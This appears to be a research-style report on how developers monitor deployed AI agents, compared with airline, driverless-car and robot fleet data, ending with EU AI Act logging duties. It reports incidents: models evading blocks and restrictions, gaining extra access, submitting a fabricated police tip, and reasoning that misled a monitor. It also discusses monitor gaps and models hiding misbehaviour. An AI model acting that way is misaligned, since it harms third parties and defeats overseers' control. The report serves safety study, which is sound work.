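Recorded runs can also serve as tests for monitors. Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. Its new blocking monitors, which stop an action before it takes effect, caught the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because the company built them in response to these incidents. Three older kinds of safeguard are a better test:

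| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks in released models | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, which blocks dangerous actions | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |

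The cyberattack classifiers would have ended all three sessions, since one flagged turn is enough. But the instructions alone triggered them, within the first 7,000 tokens, because the exercise asks for a cyberattack. The classifiers would therefore block legitimate runs too, which makes them useless in such exercises.

Auto mode has instructions not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise. The internal research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary one, which may explain the 7%. A recorded run also can't show what a model would do after a block, so the researchers resampled from some of the blocked actions. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. The researchers saw Mythos 5 make only fairly simple changes, but they didn't run enough replays to estimate how often it would eventually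 get past the blocks.

The offline monitor, a prompted version of Opus 4.8 with a second filter behind it, missed Mythos 5's activity. The model's reasoning contained repeated statements that the environment was simulated, and because of them the monitor treated the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

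Always removing the reasoning could make the monitor miss other incidents. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged only the model's own statement that it had caused harm, and none of the messages, tool calls or results. Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed this incident if the model had not stated the harm. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have people review the runs where the results differ. The tests don't include a false-alarm rate for ordinary runs, so it is unclear how much review work this would create.

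### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious failures on real websites, sorted into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. In most cases, the model couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls "persistence".

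On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated job in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

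The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

A filter that searches for network addresses or signs of an attack can help find the intrusions, but it can hardly distinguish this false tip from an ordinary contact form. To find the tip, a reviewer has to notice that the form was real, that a police department would receive it, and that the model had made up its contents. A rule that flags every form submitted to an outside website would be simpler and could have alerted someone in July.

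Replay could test whether a rule against submitting forms would have prevented the tip, as long as the form led to a simulated copy of the police website. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

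## What does central telemetry show about agents in use?

Central telemetry can show what agents ordinarily do and how far people trust them, because it includes runs that nobody complained about. Replay, by contrast, starts from a run that someone has already picked out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of record from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents on Claude. This sample covers many kinds of agent, but only one call at a time. The second is whole sessions of Claude Code, which show the work from start to finish but are nearly all programming.

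### A million tool calls

Anthropic's staff couldn't read the calls because of privacy rules, so Claude labelled them. For each call, it read the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. It then judged whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone, and scored the action's risk and independence from 1 to 10. Anthropic didn't define each score strictly, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one.

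Claude classed 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step.

The 73% is an upper bound because, in manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved but sometimes saw a person where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates comments reads text written by people, but none of them is supervising it. Claude found a person involved less often when the work was harder, in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

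The 0.8% is a share of calls, and the share of runs with an irreversible action could be far higher. If a coding agent makes 99 edits and then emails a customer in each run, irreversible actions make up 1% of its calls but occur in every run. Long coding runs lower the average because they contribute many calls to the sample. The online shop's refund agent needs only two calls to deal with a broken lamp, and one of them pays out money. Because the figure is so low, a few grading errors per thousand calls would also change it considerably. If it is accurate, the sample still contains about 8,000 irreversible actions.

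### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and many were returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

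The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If better models had been the only cause, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic therefore suspects that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that interpretation, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

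METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic reports this alongside its own finding that only one in a thousand Claude Code turns runs longer than about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's is the time the agent actually ran, so their ratio doesn't show how much of the model's ability people use. An agent might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, in which case a 42-minute turn could contain more work than METR's figure implies. METR's tasks also had no real consequences and no user who might interrupt, whereas a Claude Code turn ends whenever the agent asks a question.

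Anthropic still concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its internal data support this better than the comparison with METR does. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. (Claude judged the success here as well.)

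If Anthropic is right, most records of agents behaving well come from short, supervised work, so they are weak evidence about how an agent behaves when left alone for hours. Suppose an agent handles a shop's refunds, and for the first six months an employee checks each one and rejects the duplicates. The log for those months will contain hardly any double refunds because the employee blocked them, so it doesn't show that a manager can safely remove the check.

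### What each party can see

Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same agent session. A request often includes earlier history, so Claude could sometimes read several steps of a run at once. But requests arrive separately when an agent hands work to sub-agents or a customer returns the next day, so Anthropic can't follow how single actions add up over a long run, except in its own products, such as Claude Code. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people again used Claude Code.

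The customer who built the agent has the opposite view. In the case of the double refund, the records would be divided roughly like this:

| | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text of each request, including the refund calls | Which requests belong together, whether shop staff review refunds later, whether money moved |
| Shop | The whole workflow, including its staff's approvals | How the same model behaves for other customers, faults on the developer's servers |
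| Payment service | Two payments of $80 | The complaint, the timeout error, the model's reasoning |

No party can explain the loss from its own records. The shop comes closest, but it still needs the payment service's records. The developer may see the same mistake at a hundred shops and never learn that it cost anyone money. Similarly, some agents in Anthropic's sample appeared to place cryptocurrency trades, but the company couldn't determine whether any of the trades took place. Anthropic's data can also make an agent seem to act alone when a person checks its work at a later step that Anthropic can't see.

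Some of the traffic is testing rather than real use. In the riskiest group of calls in the sample, agents built hidden routes for stealing access keys and disguised these routes as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes many such calls were security tests run by customers, but neither the labels nor the requests reliably distinguish tests from production use.

Even a small amount of test traffic can account for most recorded cases of a rare behaviour. Suppose one call in 1,000 comes from a test and half of those tests provoke an attempted theft, while real agents attempt one in every 100,000 calls. About 98% of the recorded attempts would then come from tests. A customer could mark its test traffic, as Anthropic's documentation suggests for traces, but the developer would have no way to verify the mark. Mistaking real activity for a test is more dangerous, and it happened in the incidents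 of 2026, when Anthropic's own records listed several runs as isolated tests although they were reaching real companies.

### Looking for failures that nobody has listed

Counting events by category can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that can help find such failures by grouping similar conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model titles and describes each group. The groups are arranged from broad to narrow, and staff can browse them without opening the conversations.

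To protect privacy, the autonomy study dropped every group with too few tool calls or too few customers, so a failure that affected only one customer's agent would not appear, however often it happened. Grouping by task can also hide failures, because a double refund and a correct one would probably end up in the same group if both were summarised as "processing a customer's refund". The method is therefore better at revealing unexpected uses of agents than unexpected faults in familiar uses.

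In January 2026, Sheahan described how OpenAI searches past ChatGPT conversations for faults. A reasoning model looks for users whose mood worsened because of something ChatGPT did, quotes its evidence and explains the problem. A model then groups similar problems so that researchers see patterns instead of single complaints. The search doesn't need a list of faults in advance, and OpenAI doesn't train ChatGPT to improve this measure of users' mood.

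One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, and when the user objected several times, it kept saying there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. The judge found that ChatGPT's sources were out of date. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had said it would do in the background, though it had no way to do so. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight turns in a row by asking permission for the obvious next step. Each question would have been harmless on its own, so a grader that reads single answers would have no reason to flag it.

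Sheahan checked the method against differences OpenAI already knew about. From conversations alone, the judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. Users' public comments and OpenAI's own tests had indicated the same. This shows that the judges can recover known differences, but it doesn't measure how many unknown ones they miss.

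A separate test used conversations that human experts had labelled for severity, from 0 for no misalignment to 7 for the worst. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more closely than the older o3 did, and o3 more closely than o1. The models that agreed more closely also had higher F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of real problems found. Most of the improvement came from finding more problems. But the test set contained far more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so a larger share of the flags would be false in real use.

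A user's worsening mood only doubles the chance that a conversation breaks OpenAI's rules, so it helps in choosing which conversations to check but is a poor basis for estimating how often violations occur. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations. The other 90% would be in conversations where the user showed no worsening in mood.

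A search based on users' reactions is weakest where the harm falls on somebody else, or on the user much later, because some faults please the user at the time. The customer who received $160 for an $80 lamp has no reason to complain, and people whom GPT-4o flattered in April 2025 rated it well. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, probably as part of a romance scam, and the search found it only because the person writing the message sounded distressed.

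### Rates from monitoring and rates from tests

Developers also monitor their fleets for faults they already know about, and the resulting rates are usually far lower than those from constructed tests. The two can both be correct. Leaving false alarms aside, the rate that a monitor reports is roughly

reported rate = q × t × s

where q is the share of runs in which the agent meets the situation that tempts it, t is the chance that it then misbehaves, and s is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches. A constructed test puts the agent in the situation every time, so it measures t.

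Suppose the shop tests its agent with a refund that goes through but returns no confirmation, and the agent issues the refund again in 60% of runs. In production, the confirmation goes missing in 50 of 10,000 conversations a day, so the agent issues 30 double refunds, or 0.3% of conversations. If the monitor catches half of them, the dashboard will show 0.15%. If the payment service becomes more reliable, the dashboard figure will fall even though the agent is no better. A new model that is more careful in the test could still cause more double refunds if the shop lets it handle ten times as many refunds.

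An AI model's failure rate on difficult test prompts isn't a reliable upper limit on its failure rate in real use. GPT-5.4 passed all of OpenAI's difficult prompts about non-violent crime but still gave some bad answers about it in real use, presumably because people asked in ways that the prompts didn't cover.

The clearest comparisons so far are more about the direction of a change than its size. For example, OpenAI saw serious unwanted actions rise for GPT-5.6 Sol both in simulation and in its employees' real use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access during training when something blocked it, and that Anthropic had seen related behaviour in deployment. In a March review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) identified some mild misbehaviour that the company's alignment tests had missed, and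 took this as a sign that similar behaviour might remain undetected.

Monitoring can also be quick. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites an OpenAI agent that used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped it for another two and a half hours. Rein observes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning, and that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. However, known incidents are a biased sample, because an incident that left no evidence would have gone undetected.

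### What silence is worth

Developers also draw conclusions from what their monitors don't find. In the risk update, Anthropic argues that its earlier models could not reliably hide harmful goals across so much use, so warning signs should have appeared if any of them had such goals, and none did. Anthropic takes this as some evidence about Mythos Preview too, because it trained that model in a broadly similar way. It gives the argument less weight than before, since Mythos Preview was a larger step up in ability than earlier releases. In March, METR similarly agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

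A lack of alerts is stronger evidence when the monitor covers more runs and detects more of the violations in them. If a million runs produce no alerts, a perfect monitor rules out violation rates above about 3 in a million, but one that checks half the runs and detects half the violations in them rules out only rates above about 12 in a million. Both figures assume that the agent behaves the same whether or not it is monitored. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could do nothing suspicious for months because any attempt might be caught. It considers this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see some earlier, clumsier attempts.

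Safety filters can cover much less traffic than a developer intends. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for eleven months, across 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Counting alarms could not have revealed the gap, because a filter that is off raises none.

That disclosure came from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which also has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. Roughly half of the tokens from internal agents pass through a monitor at some point. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. The monitoring doesn't cover all agents, and there are simple ways to switch it off. Anthropic left the details out of the public version to keep them out of search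 engines and training data.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of that part of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

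They also doubted the monitoring. Examples in the unpublished version led them to think it was weaker than the public evidence suggests, so someone who reads only the public report will probably overestimate it. There may be good reasons to withhold instructions for evading a monitor, but without them outsiders can't judge how much reassurance to take when the monitor flags nothing.

METR's review was fairly light, based on the report alone and without access to Anthropic's logs. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but did neither. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made small changes to wording, clarity and method but kept its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

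The argument from silence, like METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, depends on what the models can't yet do. A more capable model would be better at hiding harm, so the same record showing no harm would be weaker evidence, even though the model could cause more of it.

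## How do airlines, driverless cars and robots use fleet data?

Airlines have long searched their flight records for early signs of trouble. US rules require airliners to carry a crash-resistant flight recorder, which investigators use to explain a single accident. Routine flight-data monitoring uses similar data, often from a second recorder that stores more measurements, to find ordinary flights that went outside set limits. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator, notes that British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines had already been doing this for over 20 years.

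One limit in the guidance is on bank angle, which is how far the aircraft rolls to one side. In a level turn, the wings must support 1.4 times the aircraft's weight at a bank angle of 45 degrees and twice its weight at 60. An airline might count every flight that exceeds 45 degrees, to see whether they cluster at one airport or in one type of aircraft, and contact the crew only if the angle reaches 60. A person still has to check the alerts, because an aircraft that switches to a parallel runway on purpose, for instance, appears to have strayed from its approach path.

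Pilots would have good reason to resist this monitoring if their employer could use it to punish them, so the software removes identifying details early on. Only a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' association, can link a flight to its crew, and the airline needs the gatekeeper's agreement to question a pilot. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), a federal rule, bars the regulator from using data from an approved programme to penalise an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also keeps the data the regulator receives confidential. These protections give airlines franker records but prevent the public from checking them.

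### Replaying a drive with new software

A driverless car records what its sensors detect and what its software decides. Before releasing new software, a developer can run it on thousands of recorded drives and see where it would have acted differently. But once the new software brakes earlier or takes another lane, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the car's sensors would have detected.

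The sensor data is part of the problem because the cameras would have seen the road from a different position. A simulator can give the software a list of nearby objects instead of images, but this tests only its driving decisions, not its ability to recognise objects. Generating new images tests both, but flaws in the images may affect the result.

The other road users also have to react. Suppose two cars travel 20 metres apart at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Neither brakes in the recording, but the new software brakes the front car at 3 metres per second squared because it sees a pedestrian near the kerb. If the car behind repeats its recorded path, it hits the front car after 3.7 seconds. A simulated driver who brakes equally hard stops 5 metres short after a one-second delay, but hits the front car after a delay of a second and a half. So whether the new software passes the test depends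 on the reaction time the developer gives the simulated driver.

Fixed recordings can also make new software look safer than it is. If another driver gave way because the old software had edged forward, that driver will give way in the replay even if the new software waits. Replayed conversations with AI agents have the same weakness.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The 82% is a better test of skill than the 100%, because software that keeps to the speed limit and cannot be drunk will not create many of these situations.

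### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, new software runs in a car on real roads while a person or older software drives. The car records what the new software would have done. Tesla has used the term since 2016 for software it tests this way in customers' cars.

Shadow mode is good at finding false alarms. If the new software would have braked hard 50 times in 100,000 miles with nothing in the way, the developer learns this before the braking causes a rear-end collision. Shadow mode also tests predictions about other people, such as whether a pedestrian crossed when the software expected them to.

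Shadow mode can't test what follows from the software's own decisions. Suppose the software tends to point the car half a degree to one side. At 15 metres per second, the car would drift about 1.3 metres in ten seconds, enough to leave its lane on many roads. But the human driver keeps the car centred, so the log contains only a tiny, constant difference between the software's steering and the driver's. If the software would have changed lanes and the driver did not, the log can't show how traffic in the other lane would have responded.

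A disagreement also doesn't show who was right. The driver may have been careless, or may have known something the sensors missed. Someone has to review the case or replay it in a simulator, and a replay again raises the problem of how other road users would react.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes on surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

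| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's figures come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, whose standing order requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including those with only minor damage.

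The human crash figures come from police records and need several adjustments. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, much as the online shop reweighted its tests to match its customers' requests. Finally, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the comparison group. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a driverless fleet with the lower figure would make it look much worse than it is.

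The percentages for single cities are easy to misread. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, but Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly close (0.67 and 0.86). Most of the difference between the percentages comes from the human drivers' rate, which is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

This is the company's own analysis, but it uses peer-reviewed methods and data that anyone can download. It also has some independent support. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police than human drivers did, though its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. In Waymo's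 newer data, injury crashes in Austin are 84% below the human rate. The two Austin results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets is therefore strong. But the comparison can't reveal dangerous behavior that hasn't yet caused a crash, or anything that happens on a freeway. It also combines all software versions. If one bad release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to a total of more than 180, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%.

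### Driving past school buses

Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early, as Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus as an obstruction and moved it off to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. A test of the feature or the new predictions alone could easily have missed the fault.

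Shadow mode might have caught it, because the wrong decision is a single step that a log would show clearly. But the test cars would have had to encounter enough school buses, and few are on the roads during the summer holidays.

According to Waymo, its field monitoring identified the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The first of 12 related citations came three days later. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. That month NHTSA opened an investigation after news footage showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recognised only later that the 22 September case was the first of a series.

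The company began installing a fix on 5 November and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It could identify them exactly because it owns every car and knows which software each one runs. These events caused no collisions, so they added nothing to the crash statistics.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

The next failure began in Phoenix, according to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars handled closures.

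On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. A passenger, Elliot Slade, wrote online that his car had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops" (SFist, 2026). The car first tried to merge into other lanes, according to *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026). A remote operator reportedly intervened (Miami Herald, *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying*).

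The committee met on 19 May, the date of Slade's post, and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had made this decision voluntarily and notified regulators itself. In June it recalled 3,871 cars and installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it detected a possible one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

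The fix wasn't enough. Waymo's recall documents list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). To turn these 11 incidents into a failure rate, an outsider would also need to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly.

California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and said these had continued after the corrections in May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). In a separate incident, filmed by another driver, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused all freeway driving, which it had offered in five of its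 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for traffic that police or others direct by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo had already fixed the fault with hand-directed traffic through new software. Rivers found that Waymo still had no final fix for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways.

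### Who noticed first?

| Failure | Evidence from Waymo | Evidence from outsiders | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, September 2025 | Field monitoring identified a case on 22 September | Citations from 25 September | Waymo, by its own account |
| Phoenix closures, April 2026 | Committee met the day after the main cluster | None in Waymo's chronology | Unclear |
| Bay Area closures, May 2026 | Committee met the next day | Police followed a car with a passenger inside | Probably people at the scene |
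| Closures, autumn 2026 | Recall documents list 11 incidents | State officials cited three cars in one closure | Unclear |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Recall for manual traffic control | Highway patrol officers were present and a driver filmed the car | Probably people at the scene |

Waymo's recall report on the spring closures doesn't explain how the company detected them. A case could have reached the committee through a passenger's call, a remote operator's note or an automatic alert, and each would be very different evidence about the telemetry.

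Waymo may have known about the first eight autumn incidents as they happened and wrongly judged that its cars could stay on freeways. Or it may have failed to detect some of them until it searched its logs later. A list compiled for a recall doesn't show which of these happened.

A fleet operator can respond quickly to a single case. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* begins on 20 April 2026, when one Waymo car encountered a flooded road. No one was on board to report the problem, but Waymo made operational changes the same day.

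### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, had a detailed recording of its worst crash, but regulators disputed how much of it the company had shown them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

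Cruise employees met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and played a video of the crash. The department later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to rely on the video to show officials the dragging. The employees did not mention the dragging aloud, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of early written reports to NHTSA. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case, it admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000. General Motors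 stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

The logs were good enough to explain what the car had done. The failure was in how the evidence reached regulators, who depended on Cruise to choose, play and describe it. Comparing a written summary that left out the dragging with the full recording would have exposed the omission.

### Robots in warehouses and factories

There is little public evidence about fleets of robots, although their operators clearly collect data centrally. Amazon, for example, announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and that an AI model trained on the robots' movements would reduce their travel time by 10%. That figure measures efficiency, but it is of little use for judging how often robots drop things, get stuck or need help.

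Most data on humanoid robots come from the manufacturers. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during about 1,250 hours of work at a BMW factory. This record of real use is more informative than a video, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing the number of failed attempts and human interventions.

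Even an unedited robot demonstration can be misleading. Like the shop's 20 test runs, a short demonstration can easily miss a failure that would occur several times in a working shift. A person may also be controlling the robot, as happened with some of Tesla's Optimus robots at a public event in October 2024. A useful log would therefore record who or what was in control at each moment. There seems to be no public dataset that compares the same robots in demonstrations and in ordinary work, so it is unknown how much their performance differs.

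### What carries over to software agents

The online shop could copy the airlines' two levels of alert. It could count every conversation in which the agent calls the refund tool twice, and have someone investigate at once if both refunds go through for the same order. Most of the double calls would be harmless, but a rise in them could reveal a slow payment service before the shop lost much money. Protecting employees, as airlines protect crews, matters too, because those who approve refunds may hide their mistakes if the log is used to discipline them.

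Waymo's experience is a good reason to compare software versions separately and count near misses. Developers can easily copy shadow mode by having a new agent choose its next action in a live conversation while the old agent continues to serve the customer. Like deployment simulation, this can't show how the customer would have responded to the new agent's action.

Numerical limits carry over less well to AI agents. A 60-degree bank in a level turn always puts the same relative load on any airliner's wings, but a $500 refund may be ordinary for a furniture shop and absurd for a bookshop, and the right limit changes with prices and policies. An agent can also cause harm without exceeding a numerical limit, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it sent the police a false tip.

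AI agents have no good equivalent of the mile. A developer can count conversations, tool calls or tokens, but a single tool call could do anything from reading a file to deleting a database. Miles vary too, so Waymo adjusts for location, but it can draw on decades of crash and traffic records for human drivers in the same cities. Few businesses have comparable records of their employees' errors, such as how often they paid a refund twice.

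Crash reporting depends on events that are hard to dispute, such as an airbag inflating or a collision, which usually leaves damage or a witness. When an agent refunds a customer twice, there may be neither, so the shop may not know it has anything to report. Some AI laws require companies to report serious incidents, but a rule for agents would first have to define which events trigger a report. A rule that covered only proven harm would leave out unsafe actions that happened to cause none, as when a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

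## Who must keep the logs, and who may read them?

The online shop can largely decide what its refund agent's log contains and when to delete it. If the shop also used an agent to screen job applicants in the European Union, it would have to keep that agent's logs for at least six months. This duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and starts on 2 December 2027.

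### The EU's logging duties

The logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for the purposes in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They also include AI in some products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

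*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* requires the same of the deployer. A deployer with reason to believe that the system presents a risk must also stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, some of which may come from deployers.

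Each company must keep only the logs under its control. If an employer rents a hiring agent that runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the model's inputs while the employer holds the record of whom its staff rejected. Neither retention rule requires a shared identifier to join the two. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

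The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products listed in Annex I. It did not postpone Article 72, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should plan their monitoring, with a voluntary template. Separate requirements under machinery law must apply to machines, including factory robots, by 2 August 2028.

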